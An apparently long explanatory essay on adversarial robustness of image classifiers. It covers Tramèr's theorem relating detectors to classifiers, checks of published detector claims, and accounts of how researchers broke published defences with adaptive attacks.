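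For example, suppose inputs are points on a line, with the only natural input of class A at 0 and the only natural input of class B at 5, and the attacker can move either by up to 4. The A input can end up anywhere from −4 to 4, so the detector may answer only "A" or "reject" in that range. The B input can end up anywhere from 1 to 9, so the detector may answer only "B" or "reject" in that range. The ranges overlap from 1 to 4, so the detector must reject everything there. Suppose it labels everything below 1 as A and everything above 4 as B.

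The new classifier has to withstand an attack budget of 2, so the attacker can move an input from 0 as far as 2, or from 5 as far as 3. Given the point 2, the classifier searches from 0 to 4, and every accepted point it finds is labelled A. Given 3, it searches from 1 to 5, and every accepted point it finds is labelled B. At 2.5 it would find accepted points of both classes and could answer either way, but the attacker can't reach 2.5 from either 0 or 5.

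The line also shows where the factor of two comes from. A detector can be robust at any budget below 5, the point at which the attacker can turn the A input into the B input. A classifier can be robust only at budgets below 2.5, because at 2.5 or more the attacker can move both inputs to the same position, and one label can't be right for both.

Engineers have long known the same relation from error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits a single bit as 00000 or 11111. If noise flips up to four digits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither valid word. If noise flips up to two, the receiver can also correct the error by choosing the nearer valid word, so 11000 becomes 00000 and 11100 becomes 11111. These limits of four and two match the figures on the line. In Tramèr's comparison, a natural image is a valid word and an adversarial example is a garbled one. The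 classifier has no list of valid images, so it searches for any image that the detector accepts.

### Going the other way

Theorem 5 proves the converse, that a classifier with robust risk $\beta$ at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector whose risk and robust risk at $\epsilon$ are both at most $\beta$. The detector labels an image with the classifier, then searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ for one that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the original image as too close to a boundary between classes.

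The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the classifier is robust on $x$ at $\epsilon/2$, but the detector accepts some $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$ and gives it a wrong label. Because the detector accepted $x'$, the classifier must give the same wrong label to every point within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$, including the point halfway between $x$ and $x'$. But the halfway point is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, where the classifier gives only the correct label.

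The detector that Theorem 5 constructs is less accurate on natural images than the original classifier. It accepts and correctly labels a natural image only if the classifier is robust on that image, so its accuracy on natural images equals the classifier's robust accuracy. For example, the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model falls from 93.68% to 73.71% under attack at 8/255. Theorem 5 would turn this model into a detector for changes of up to 16/255, but the detector would reject a fifth of all natural images even though the model labels them correctly. Theorem 4 involves no such loss, because the classifier it produces gives the same label as the detector on every natural image that the detector accepts.

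Tramèr states both theorems for an arbitrary metric, meaning any distance that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Those properties are enough for Theorem 4, but the proof of Theorem 5 also needs a point halfway between two inputs. Such a point always exists under L2 and L-infinity, but not under some other metrics, such as the number of changed pixels, which JSMA limits. Suppose two natural images of different classes differ in a single pixel, and the attacker may change one pixel. Half that budget allows no change at all, so any accurate classifier is robust at $\epsilon/2$. Yet no detector can be robust at $\epsilon$, because the attacker can turn one natural image into the other. Theorem 5 as printed is therefore too general, though this does not affect the image detectors that Tramèr goes on to discuss.

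A corollary in the same paper also seems to contain a slip. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proved that on certain problems, every classifier with risk below some level must have a robust risk of at least $\beta$ at budget $\epsilon$. Tramèr extends this to detectors and gives $\epsilon/2$ as the budget at which they must fail, but Theorem 4 appears to give $2\epsilon$. If a detector had a robust risk below $\beta$ at $2\epsilon$, the construction would turn it into a classifier with a robust risk below $\beta$ at $\epsilon$, which Tsipras and colleagues ruled out. The same argument does not work at $\epsilon/2$. On the line above, every classifier fails on at least one of the two inputs at a budget of 3, but the detector is perfectly robust at 1.5 and remains so up to 4. With the correction, the trade-off still holds for detectors, but at a budget four times as large as the printed one.

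### A search that nobody can afford

None of this proves that robust detectors are impossible. If a robust detector exists, so does a robust classifier, and most researchers assume that a robust classifier exists because human vision seems to be one.

Tramèr's classifier is also far too slow to use. It has to find an accepted image near a rejected one, and because the detector is usually a neural network, this is an optimisation problem with no efficient general solution. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could take only two settings, there would be about $10^{925}$ candidates. A gradient search might find an accepted image, whose label would be just as trustworthy, but the search isn't guaranteed to succeed. The paper's main open problem is whether a detector can be converted into a classifier efficiently. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, at least with this approach.

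Results about computing time do not carry over to detectors, because an efficient robust detector would imply only a slow classifier. Such a detector could therefore still exist for the artificial problems of Garg and colleagues and of Bubeck and colleagues.

The theorem is therefore useful against a detector's claims only if a slow robust classifier would be about as surprising as a fast one.

### Data or computation

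Tramèr argues that a much more robust classifier would still matter even if it were very slow, because a shortage of training data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computing power does. His construction uses the finished detector unchanged and needs no more training images. If the detector works as well as claimed, the same data is therefore enough to produce such a classifier, though each answer could take a very long time.

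Tramèr has two main pieces of evidence that computing power is not what holds back robust classifiers. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, and proved that a robust classifier needs more examples than an ordinary one, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the networks evidently have enough capacity and computing time to fit the data, and fall short only on new images. He adds that his classifier uses unlimited computation only when it labels an image. Unlimited computation during training should be more powerful, but nobody knew how to use that to achieve robustness either.

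Later work supports part of this. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that when the dataset stays the same size, both accuracy and certified accuracy level off with longer training.

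But image generators can in effect turn computing power into training data. In October 2020, a CIFAR-10 model trained on no extra data had a robust accuracy of 57.14% at 8/255, according to RobustBench. Bartoldson and colleagues' model reached 73.71%, more than 16 points higher, without any new photographs. The leaderboard lists it as using no extra data either, because its 300 million additional images are synthetic. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that when the synthetic images are good enough, developers do best to enlarge the network and the dataset at roughly the same rate, so a bigger dataset is of limited use without the computation to match.

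Computation at the moment of classification matters more for the theorem, because that is when the constructed classifier needs it. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved that a defence that does extra work after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model. Their result concerns generative tasks and rests on several strong cryptographic assumptions. Experiments on language models offer some support. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites work by Zaremba and colleagues (2025) in which more computation per answer made models more robust.

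No comparable gain seems to be known for CIFAR-10 classifiers. RobustBench would not show one anyway, because it excludes models that run an optimisation loop while classifying. So the premise still looks reasonable for image classifiers, but it is less secure than it was in 2022.

### Fourteen detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Seven appeared earlier: those by Grosse, Feinman, Ma, Lee and Roth (each with colleagues), an ImageNet detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel, and the multi-layer detector from *When Not to Classify*, by Miller and colleagues. The other seven are by Ma and Liu (2019) and by Raghuram (2021), Yin (2020), Li (2019), Xu (2018), Jha (2019) and Yu (2019), each with colleagues.

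Few of the papers report the robust risk defined above. Where they give a false positive rate (FPR) and a false negative rate (FNR, the share of adversarial images that the detector misses), Tramèr bounds the risk by

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f_{\text{det}}) \le \text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + R(f_{\text{det}}),$$

where the last term is the ordinary error on natural images. For the CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, the three terms are at most 20%, 19% and 5%. They add up to 44%, which leaves a claimed robust accuracy of at least 56%. Some images may fall under two of these headings, so the true claim could be higher.

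The table compares each claim at budget $\epsilon$ with the best robust accuracy that Tramèr could find for a classifier at $\epsilon/2$.

| Detector | Images | Distance | Budget ε | Detector's claim at ε (at least) | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L-infinity | 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | L2 | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | L2 | 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
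| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 | 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
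| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2 | 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Ma and Liu | ImageNet | L-infinity | 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | L-infinity | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L-infinity | 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

The results claimed for 12 of the 14 detectors would imply a classifier more robust than the best one known. Miller and colleagues, for example, claim 75% accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.9. By Theorem 4, a slow classifier built from their detector would be 75% accurate at 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. Either they had greatly improved robust classification without mentioning it, or their attacks were too weak. None of the 12 papers claimed such an improvement. Tramèr compares this to a claimed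 mathematical breakthrough whose method would also prove something much stronger that the paper never discusses. Scott Aaronson lists this as a sign that the breakthrough is wrong.

The MNIST claim by Raghuram and colleagues fails for a simpler reason. A budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class, so for a typical image the attacker can submit a genuine example of a different digit. Raghuram and colleagues did test attacks designed against their detector, but an attack that left 74% accuracy at this budget must have been far from the strongest one.

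Roth and colleagues and Jha and colleagues are the exceptions. But passing the check did not mean that a detector worked, because the comparison can expose only extravagant claims, and a modest claim can be just as wrong. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced Roth and colleagues' detection rate to 0% by matching logits.

The check also relies on a strict reading of the papers' claims. Many papers report results against only a few fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. The budgets are approximate too. The 2.7 given for Feinman and colleagues matches the average size of the changes in one of their attacks, not the maximum. Still, people use such figures to decide whether a detector is any good, and that depends on how it does in the worst case.

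### Whether newer classifiers change the table

The figures in the last column date from 2022, and a better classifier could make some of the claims look less extraordinary. It wouldn't change the two exceptions, which were already below the best classifier.

Four of the CIFAR-10 claims still imply higher robust accuracy than any reported. Robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget lets the attacker do everything a smaller one does. The best reported figures at 8/255 are 73.71% on RobustBench and 74.97% from Wu and colleagues' own test, but Lee and colleagues' claim implies 81% at 10/255, and Li and colleagues' implies 80% at 13/255. For L2 changes, the best reported accuracy at a budget of 0.5 is 86.06%, while Yin and colleagues' claim implies 90% at 0.85.

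For Ma and Liu's CIFAR-10 claim to hold, a classifier would need 96% accuracy against changes of up to 2/255. No model on the RobustBench list for 8/255 reaches 96% even without an attack, and the highest gets 95.23%. But the gap is small, and a network trained to resist smaller changes might do better.

The other three CIFAR-10 rows are unresolved, because they compare L2 accuracy at budgets between 1.35 and 2, and a score at 0.5 is little evidence of accuracy at those budgets. Feinman and colleagues' row is the most likely to have changed, since a classifier would need to gain only seven points, while Miller and colleagues' would need a gain of 45. The ImageNet comparisons used classifiers from 2019, and the easiest gap to close there would be Yu and colleagues' 7% against 5%. On MNIST, no classifier could support a claim at a budget that turns most digits into other digits.

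The leaderboard may be missing some recent work. Bunzel notes that the newest models on its CIFAR-10 lists date from 2024, and that only 20 of them are for L2 changes.

We can apply the same arithmetic to RADAR. At 16/255, joint attacks succeeded at most 6% of the time against any of its detectors, and the false positive rate was 5%. If we allow a generous 10% for the classifier's ordinary mistakes, the claimed robust accuracy is 79% at 16/255. That implies 79% at 8/255, which is higher than the best CIFAR-10 classifier achieves. However, an attacker with a budget of 16/255 may also make smaller changes, and some attacks succeeded 17% of the time in Lapid and colleagues' tests across different budgets. Using 17% instead of 6% lowers the implied accuracy to 68%, which is not remarkable, so the check is inconclusive for RADAR.

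### Certified classifiers and detectors

Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison because their accuracy figures are proven. The classifier from Zhang and colleagues (2020) has a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255. By Theorem 5, it can be converted into a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. The fast certified detector from Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) reached 37% at 8/255. When the budgets are doubled, the classifier's 33% at 8/255 implies a slow detector with 33% at 16/255, and the fast detector reached 32% there.

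Tramèr thinks the match supports his view that, with current methods, a detector can handle about twice the perturbation that a classifier can. He also points out that the theorem matters less here, because anyone with unlimited time could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the budget. A slow classifier with much better certified accuracy would therefore not be surprising. The match was found for only one pair of methods, at two budgets.

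A certification procedure offers a practical version of Theorem 5. The defender runs it on each incoming image and rejects the image if the procedure cannot guarantee a constant label within $\epsilon/2$. This is much faster than an exhaustive search, but it also rejects robust images that the procedure fails to certify.

### When rejecting has a price

The definition of robust risk doesn't penalise a detector for rejecting any altered image. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that this rewards detectors nobody would want. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly smudged speed-limit sign, a person may have to step in, and an attacker could cause this deliberately.

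One example is CCAT, a method by Stutz and colleagues (2020) that rejects images on which the network has low confidence. On MNIST, it rejected only 1.82% of natural images, and its robust accuracy under Tramèr's definition was 75.5% against changes of up to 0.4 in the L-infinity norm. But for 99.3% of the test images, Chen and colleagues found a change of at most 0.02 that made CCAT reject the image.

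They therefore add a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For changes up to $\alpha\epsilon$, the detector must give the correct label, and a rejection counts as an error. For larger changes, up to $\epsilon$, it may also reject. With $\alpha = 0$ the resulting risk is robust risk with detection, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary robust risk of a classifier.

Chen and colleagues then analyse a detector that rejects every image within $\delta\epsilon$ of the boundary between two classes. They prove that its error is no greater than the robust risk of the underlying classifier at the budget

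$$\epsilon' = \max\{(\alpha + \delta)\,\epsilon,\; (1 - \delta)\,\epsilon\}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ and $\delta = 1/2$ gives $\epsilon' = \epsilon/2$, which is Theorem 5 again. For other values of $\alpha$, the best choice is $\delta = (1 - \alpha)/2$, and the classifier then has to be robust at

$$\epsilon' = \frac{1 + \alpha}{2}\,\epsilon.$$

If the detector must correctly label every input changed by up to half the budget, for instance, the underlying classifier has to be robust at three quarters of the full budget. The advantage of being allowed to reject shrinks steadily as rejecting small changes is penalised more heavily, and it vanishes at $\alpha = 1$.

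Chen and colleagues also built a working version, called CPR. It starts from an adversarially trained network and uses a few steps of PGD to search near each incoming image for one that the network labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the incoming image. They tested CPR against attacks designed to defeat it.

On MNIST, they trained the network for a budget of 0.3 and rejected images within 0.1 of a boundary, which meant rejecting about 1% of the natural images that the network labels correctly. Then they attacked it at 0.4. By the formula above, with $\alpha = 0$, the detector at 0.4 should do about as well as the classifier at 0.3. It failed on 9.6% of the images. The same kind of network with a simple confidence threshold failed on 8.4% at 0.3 and on every image at 0.4. The result also passes Tramèr's check, since 90.4% accuracy at 0.4 implies a classifier with 90.4% accuracy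 at 0.2, and the classifier he used for comparison had 94% at 0.25.

The gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller. To keep the rejection rate for correctly labelled natural images near 5%, Chen and colleagues could search only about 1.4/255 around each image. Against perturbations of 8/255, the best version of CPR failed on 42.9% of images, compared with 50.0% for a confidence threshold on the same kind of network. At 16/255, the figures were 78.1% and 84.9%. To achieve the full doubling in Theorem 5, the detector would have to search 8/255 around each image, and it would then reject or mislabel roughly half of all natural images. On photographs, the loss of natural accuracy therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than the computation required.

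These figures come from CPR's designers, who measured robustness on only 1,000 images per dataset. But the underlying classifier can account for the reported results, which makes them easier to believe than most of those in the table.

### Seeing the test images first

Both theorems assume that the defender fixes the detector before the attacker chooses an image. A transductive defence relaxes this assumption by letting the defender choose a model for each batch of test images after receiving the whole batch, without labels and with any altered images included.

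Rejectron, an algorithm described in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), combines this with rejection. It first trains an ordinary classifier. Then it repeatedly looks for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training images but disagrees with it on as many test images as possible. Rejectron rejects the images on which the two disagree, because the training data don't determine the answer there. Its guarantees hold even for arbitrary test inputs, with no perturbation budget. But Palumbo, Guo and colleagues report in *Two Heads are Better than One* (2023) that it performed poorly in practice with deep networks under an attack designed for transductive defences.

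Palumbo and colleagues returned to limited budgets and used the construction from Theorem 5 to design a defence. They note that people had until then mostly cited Tramèr's work to cast doubt on detectors. Their idealised defender looks for a classifier whose label is constant within $\epsilon/3$ of a point one third of the way from each original image to its altered copy. She then rejects any image within $\epsilon/3$ of a decision boundary. The reasoning adds one step to the halfway-point argument. If she accepts the altered copy, the label is also constant within $\epsilon/3$ of it. The point two thirds of the way along lies in both regions, so the original and the altered copy must have the same label.

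The theorem requires that some classifier be perfectly robust at $2\epsilon/3$, whereas earlier work on transduction without rejection needed one at $2\epsilon$. Its bound on the number of training examples also improves on the one for rejection alone, growing in proportion to the complexity of the family of classifiers rather than exponentially. But the defender doesn't know the original images, so she can't locate the point one third of the way along. She has to find a classifier whose label is constant over a wider area, and there may not be one.

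A practical method based on the idea reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Palumbo and colleagues compare this with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the time, though that classifier could not reject inputs and had no advance access to the test images.

### Patches and other changes without a distance

An adversarial patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, is a small block of the image that the attacker can change freely. Tramèr notes that his theorem does not cover patches, because patch size does not obey the triangle inequality.

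Suppose an attacker changes a 5 by 5 block of pixels in the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image, then another in the bottom right. Each patch has 25 pixels, but the smallest single block that covers both is the entire image, which has 1,024. The triangle inequality would allow at most 50. A detector that is robust to any one patch may therefore accept and mislabel an image with two. If the slow classifier searched around an image with one patch, it could find an image with two and return the wrong label.

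The argument needs only a small change to cover attacks such as patches, which have no distance to halve. Palumbo and colleagues describe an attacker by the set of images she can reach in one move, and define a second set for those she can reach in two. A detector that is robust to any two patches gives a slow classifier that is robust to any one, because when one patch has been added, every image the classifier searches is at most two patches away from the original. A claim of robustness to one patch implies nothing about classifiers, so the designers of patch detectors would have to test against two patches before anyone could compare their detectors with classifiers.

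## How published defences have fared when others re-tested them

Tramèr's theorem can make a claim about a detector look implausible, but only an attack can show that the claim is false. Many times since 2017, one group has published a defence and reported that known attacks mostly fail against it. Another group has then studied how the defence works, built an attack for it, and succeeded on most images at the same perturbation budget.

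The obvious remedy was for designers to attack their own defences before publishing. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the newer defences were more robust, they re-tested thirteen of them, and all thirteen did worse than their designers had claimed.

### Choosing the thirteen

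Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that had appeared at three leading machine-learning conferences. If two defences rested on the same idea, or looked likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. The designers had all released their code or supplied it on request. Each attack stayed within the threat model of the original paper. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed the results.

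"Nearly all" slightly overstates it for this sample, since by Tramèr and colleagues' own account two of the thirteen papers had no analysis of adaptive attacks and a third had no explicit one. Still, most of the designers had tried and failed to break their own defences, which outsiders later broke. The outsiders needed no new techniques. They looked for weak points in each paper and its code, started with something close to plain gradient descent, and made the attack more complicated only when that failed.

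### A classifier with too many parts

In 2019, Li and colleagues published a generative classifier, which scores each possible label by how well it would explain the image. One network turns the image and a candidate label into a short random code, and two more use that code to predict the image and the label. Each label's score has four terms, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. A detector then rejects images whose class probabilities are unusual for their label. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's input is a hidden layer of an ordinary network instead of the pixels.

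Standard attacks did badly against this defence, but random noise cut its accuracy on MNIST below 50% after a few thousand tries per image. This worked because the defence's own randomness made it mislabel 5% to 10% of unaltered images, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the defence mislabelled it.

Tramèr and colleagues then found that three of the four terms hardly differed from one label to the next, so they ran PGD on the fourth term alone, drawing 100 random codes per label instead of 10. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Although the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector, the detector caught only 20% of the altered MNIST images and 10% of the altered CIFAR-10 images.

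On CIFAR-10, a simpler attack used feature matching, because everything else in the defence depends on the hidden-layer features. It fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. On MNIST, each adversarial example worked about 90% of the time, and the failures seem to come from the defence's randomness. When the random draws were fixed, the attack succeeded on every image.

### The defence they expected to survive

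Tramèr and colleagues initially thought that Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, by Yin and colleagues (2020), would resist their attacks. The defence uses one detector per class. The "gibbon" detector, for example, learns to give high scores to natural pictures of gibbons and low scores to altered pictures of anything else. In one version, an ordinary classifier labels the image, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects it. In the other, the detector with the highest score supplies the label, without a separate classifier.

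The designers had built a sensible adaptive attack. It first made the classifier give a wrong label, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. But only the detector for the label the classifier gives matters. If the classifier labels the image "gibbon" and the attack raises the "ostrich" detector's score, the attack has used up some of the allowed perturbation, and the "gibbon" detector may still reject the image.

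The better attack targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn. For each one, it pushed the classifier just past the boundary for that label, then raised the score of the matching detector. It kept the best of the nine results. With perturbations of up to 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the version with a separate classifier, and from 55% to 37% for the version without one. Ordinary adversarial training achieves more than 37%.

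Both figures are above zero, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a better attack would lower them much. Doubling the number of steps and using ten random starting points removed only one more percentage point.

### Two tests and four losses

*Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, by Hu and colleagues (2019), combines two checks that seem to conflict. The first, much like the one in *The Odds are Odd*, rejects an image if random noise changes the prediction too much. The second runs an attack on the incoming image and rejects it if the attack needs too many steps to change the label. A natural image tends to be stable under random noise but close to a decision boundary in some direction. Most adversarial examples fail one check or the other.

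Hu and colleagues attacked their own detector using the sum of four losses, two of which had no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first loss would dominate the others. They also found that the PGD code didn't reduce each gradient entry to its sign. The cross-entropy gradient can be as small as $10^{-5}$ when a network is confident, so without this operation the attack barely changes the input. The detector's second check used the same code to count attack steps, so the omission probably weakened the defence too.

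They abandoned the combined loss. First they made a high-confidence adversarial example $x'$ with 100 ordinary PGD steps. Then they looked along the straight line back to the original image $x$:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1 - \alpha)\,x.$$

With $\alpha$ near 1, the image is stable under noise but too far from the boundary. Moving it towards the original brings it closer to the boundary, until noise changes its label. An image in between often passes both checks, and a binary search finds it. If the search fails, the attacker starts again with another $x'$. This attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the altered images.

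### Smaller mistakes

Corrections that sound almost trivial broke several of the other defences. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with Yin and colleagues' two versions for comparison.

| Defence | L-infinity budget | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble Diversity (several networks trained to disagree) | 0.01 | 48% | 0% |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy (a new training loss) | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |
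| Error Correcting Codes (networks that each learn a yes-or-no task) | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup Inference (blends the input with other images) | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net (deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image) | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, with classifier | 8/255 | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, detectors only | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

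Persistence was enough to break Ensemble Diversity. Its original evaluation used many attacks, but three of them were close variants of one another, and each ran for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running more steps lowered it to 20% at 50 steps and 10% at 250, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. An attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original fooled the model on the remaining images.

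Error Correcting Codes plotted accuracy against perturbation budget, as good practice recommends, and cited the fall in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking. But the network still labelled nearly 40% of images correctly at a budget of 0.5, and this failure to reach zero was evidence of masking. The cause was a pair of logarithms in the code that made the gradients numerically unstable.

Mixup Inference's designers had tested it by running an ordinary attack several times and averaging the resulting perturbations. If each perturbation fails, their average is unlikely to work. Tramèr and colleagues included the defence's blending step in their attack, and accuracy fell to within 1.4 percentage points of what the same adversarially trained network achieved without the defence.

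### Why testing in good faith isn't enough

Defences can fail re-tests even when their designers tested them in good faith. Designers can only show that their own attacks failed, and they tend to stop looking for faults at that point because they have the result they hoped for. An attacker whose attack fails has a reason to keep looking.

Many designers test a new defence with an attack that was adaptive for an earlier defence but is static for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues counter with an informal "no-free-lunch theorem" that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but still isn't robust, so testing against earlier attacks is only a sanity check.

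A well-chosen attack can still fail because of errors in its implementation. One of the thirteen defences was a detector for speech recognition. It transcribes part of a recording, in the simplest case the first half, and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. Its designers tested it with an attack that Tramèr and colleagues thought was almost exactly right. But the attack sometimes failed even with no limit on distortion, when it should always have succeeded. The designers had not released their attack code, so outsiders could not find the fault. A new version of the attack succeeded every time, with a median distortion of 46 units on a 65,536-level scale, compared with 41 for the undefended system.

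### Testing the attack instead of the defence

Zimmermann and colleagues compare a robustness claim to a mathematical theorem. A reader who finds a mistake in a proof can reject the proof without proving the opposite result. With defences, critics have had to produce a working attack before anyone would doubt the claim. The planted-example test lets them show a flaw in the evaluation instead, when the designers' attack fails to find an adversarial example that is known to exist.

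They applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, three of which were detectors. Six of the thirteen had also been in Tramèr and colleagues' sample. An attack passed if it succeeded on at least 95% of the planted examples. Eleven of the original attacks failed the test.

Nine of those eleven belonged to defences that other researchers had already broken. Zimmermann and colleagues looked more closely at the other two, which had no known break. Sarkar and colleagues (2021) had reported 60.15% robust accuracy for one of them, a training method, but their attack found only 4% of the planted examples. Their code had let part of the network keep adjusting while the attack ran. When Zimmermann and colleagues froze that part and ran the attack for 75 steps instead of 20, it found every planted example and cut the real defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

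The second was ML-LOO, a detector by Yang and colleagues (2020) that examines how much each input feature contributes to the network's answer. The original attack did not account for the detector. Adding feature matching to it reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but its designers had used the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so the attack sometimes corrected the network's existing mistakes. The planted task can't reveal this flaw because the modified network labels every original image correctly. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing found more than 75% of them.

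The test can also be too strict. Four of the improved attacks failed it even though they had badly damaged the real defences. Since all thirteen defences were breakable, the experiment doesn't show whether a competent evaluation of a robust defence would pass.

### Three breaks by changing one line

Defences are still being published and then broken. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence that a leading computer-security conference had just accepted. The defence's paper claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an L-infinity budget of 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same mid-grey square, so no classifier can be more than about 10% accurate across the ten digits.

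The paper also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% with one, so its attack was less effective than leaving the inputs unchanged.

Carlini broke the defence by changing one line of its evaluation code. The code used BPDA, which substitutes a smooth function when working backwards, around a component whose real gradient worked. Removing the substitute reduced accuracy to 0%. The designers replied that the released code was incomplete and added a rounding step that the paper had not mentioned. Rounding needs BPDA, but the new code lacked it, so Carlini added it and broke the defence again. A third version followed some weeks later with about 300 lines of changes, and he broke it by disabling one line.

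A year earlier, the same conference had accepted a paper with another impossible claim. It reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5, although pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

Carlini says he has broken more than 30 published defences and about a dozen unpublished ones. He finds it strange that so few others do this work when so many now could. He has offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next defence paper at a top security conference before he does.

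### Whether a program could do the breaking

Tramèr and colleagues argue that people must design adaptive attacks by hand and that no automated tool will ever be able to evaluate defences comprehensively. They cite AutoAttack, an automated attack that its creators had run on four of the same thirteen defences. It only partially succeeded against two of the four, while the hand-designed attacks broke both completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many detectors, because it cannot account for a "reject" answer.

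But ready-made attacks do break some defences. A defence by Mustafa and colleagues (2019), included in Zimmermann and colleagues' sample, kept 32% accuracy against its designers' PGD attack. Two of AutoAttack's components, neither tailored to this defence, reduced that to 8% and 0.7%.

The "no-free-lunch" argument also doesn't fully support the claim about automation. It rules out a fixed attack that works on every defence, but not a program that, like Tramèr and colleagues, could read a paper, inspect the code, guess at the weak point and write a new attack. Some of this work is also routine. Each of Carlini's three breaks in 2024 depended on a single line, though someone had to identify that line first.

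### Two detectors from 2026

Designers of image detectors now usually test them against attacks on the detector itself, and in one case they report that most of those attacks succeeded. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it as a "verifier", using images that fool the classifier, challenge the verifier and produce hidden-layer activations like those of the wrong class. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns a low probability to the classifier's label.

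At a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, about 57% of the adversarial images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier, with a false positive rate of 5.6%. The verifier did far better than older scores attacked in the same way. Even so, the whole system would have roughly the same accuracy under attack as Mądry and colleagues' classifier, which keeps 44% accuracy at that budget without a detector, although the verifier's system is more accurate on unaltered images. The attacks aimed at one chosen label per image, so trying all nine wrong labels, as Tramèr and colleagues did with Yin and colleagues' detectors, might get more images through.

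Under an L2 attack, 96% got past. The L2 budget was 3.0, six times the usual one for CIFAR-10, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also left out the activation patterns and found that the patterns mainly helped accuracy on natural images, while most of the robustness came from training against attacks on the verifier.

Detectors that read a classifier's hidden layers stop working when the owner replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses this problem with a detector that reads four layers and a small adapter that lets it carry over to a new network. Every attack in the final test was designed to fool the classifier and the detector together, always weighting the two goals equally. The AUC below is averaged over three image collections and three pairs of networks.

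| Attack | Steps | AUC of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1 | 0.84 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.87 |
| Carlini–Wagner style | 40 | 0.89 |
| PGD with adjusted step sizes | 100 | 0.91 |

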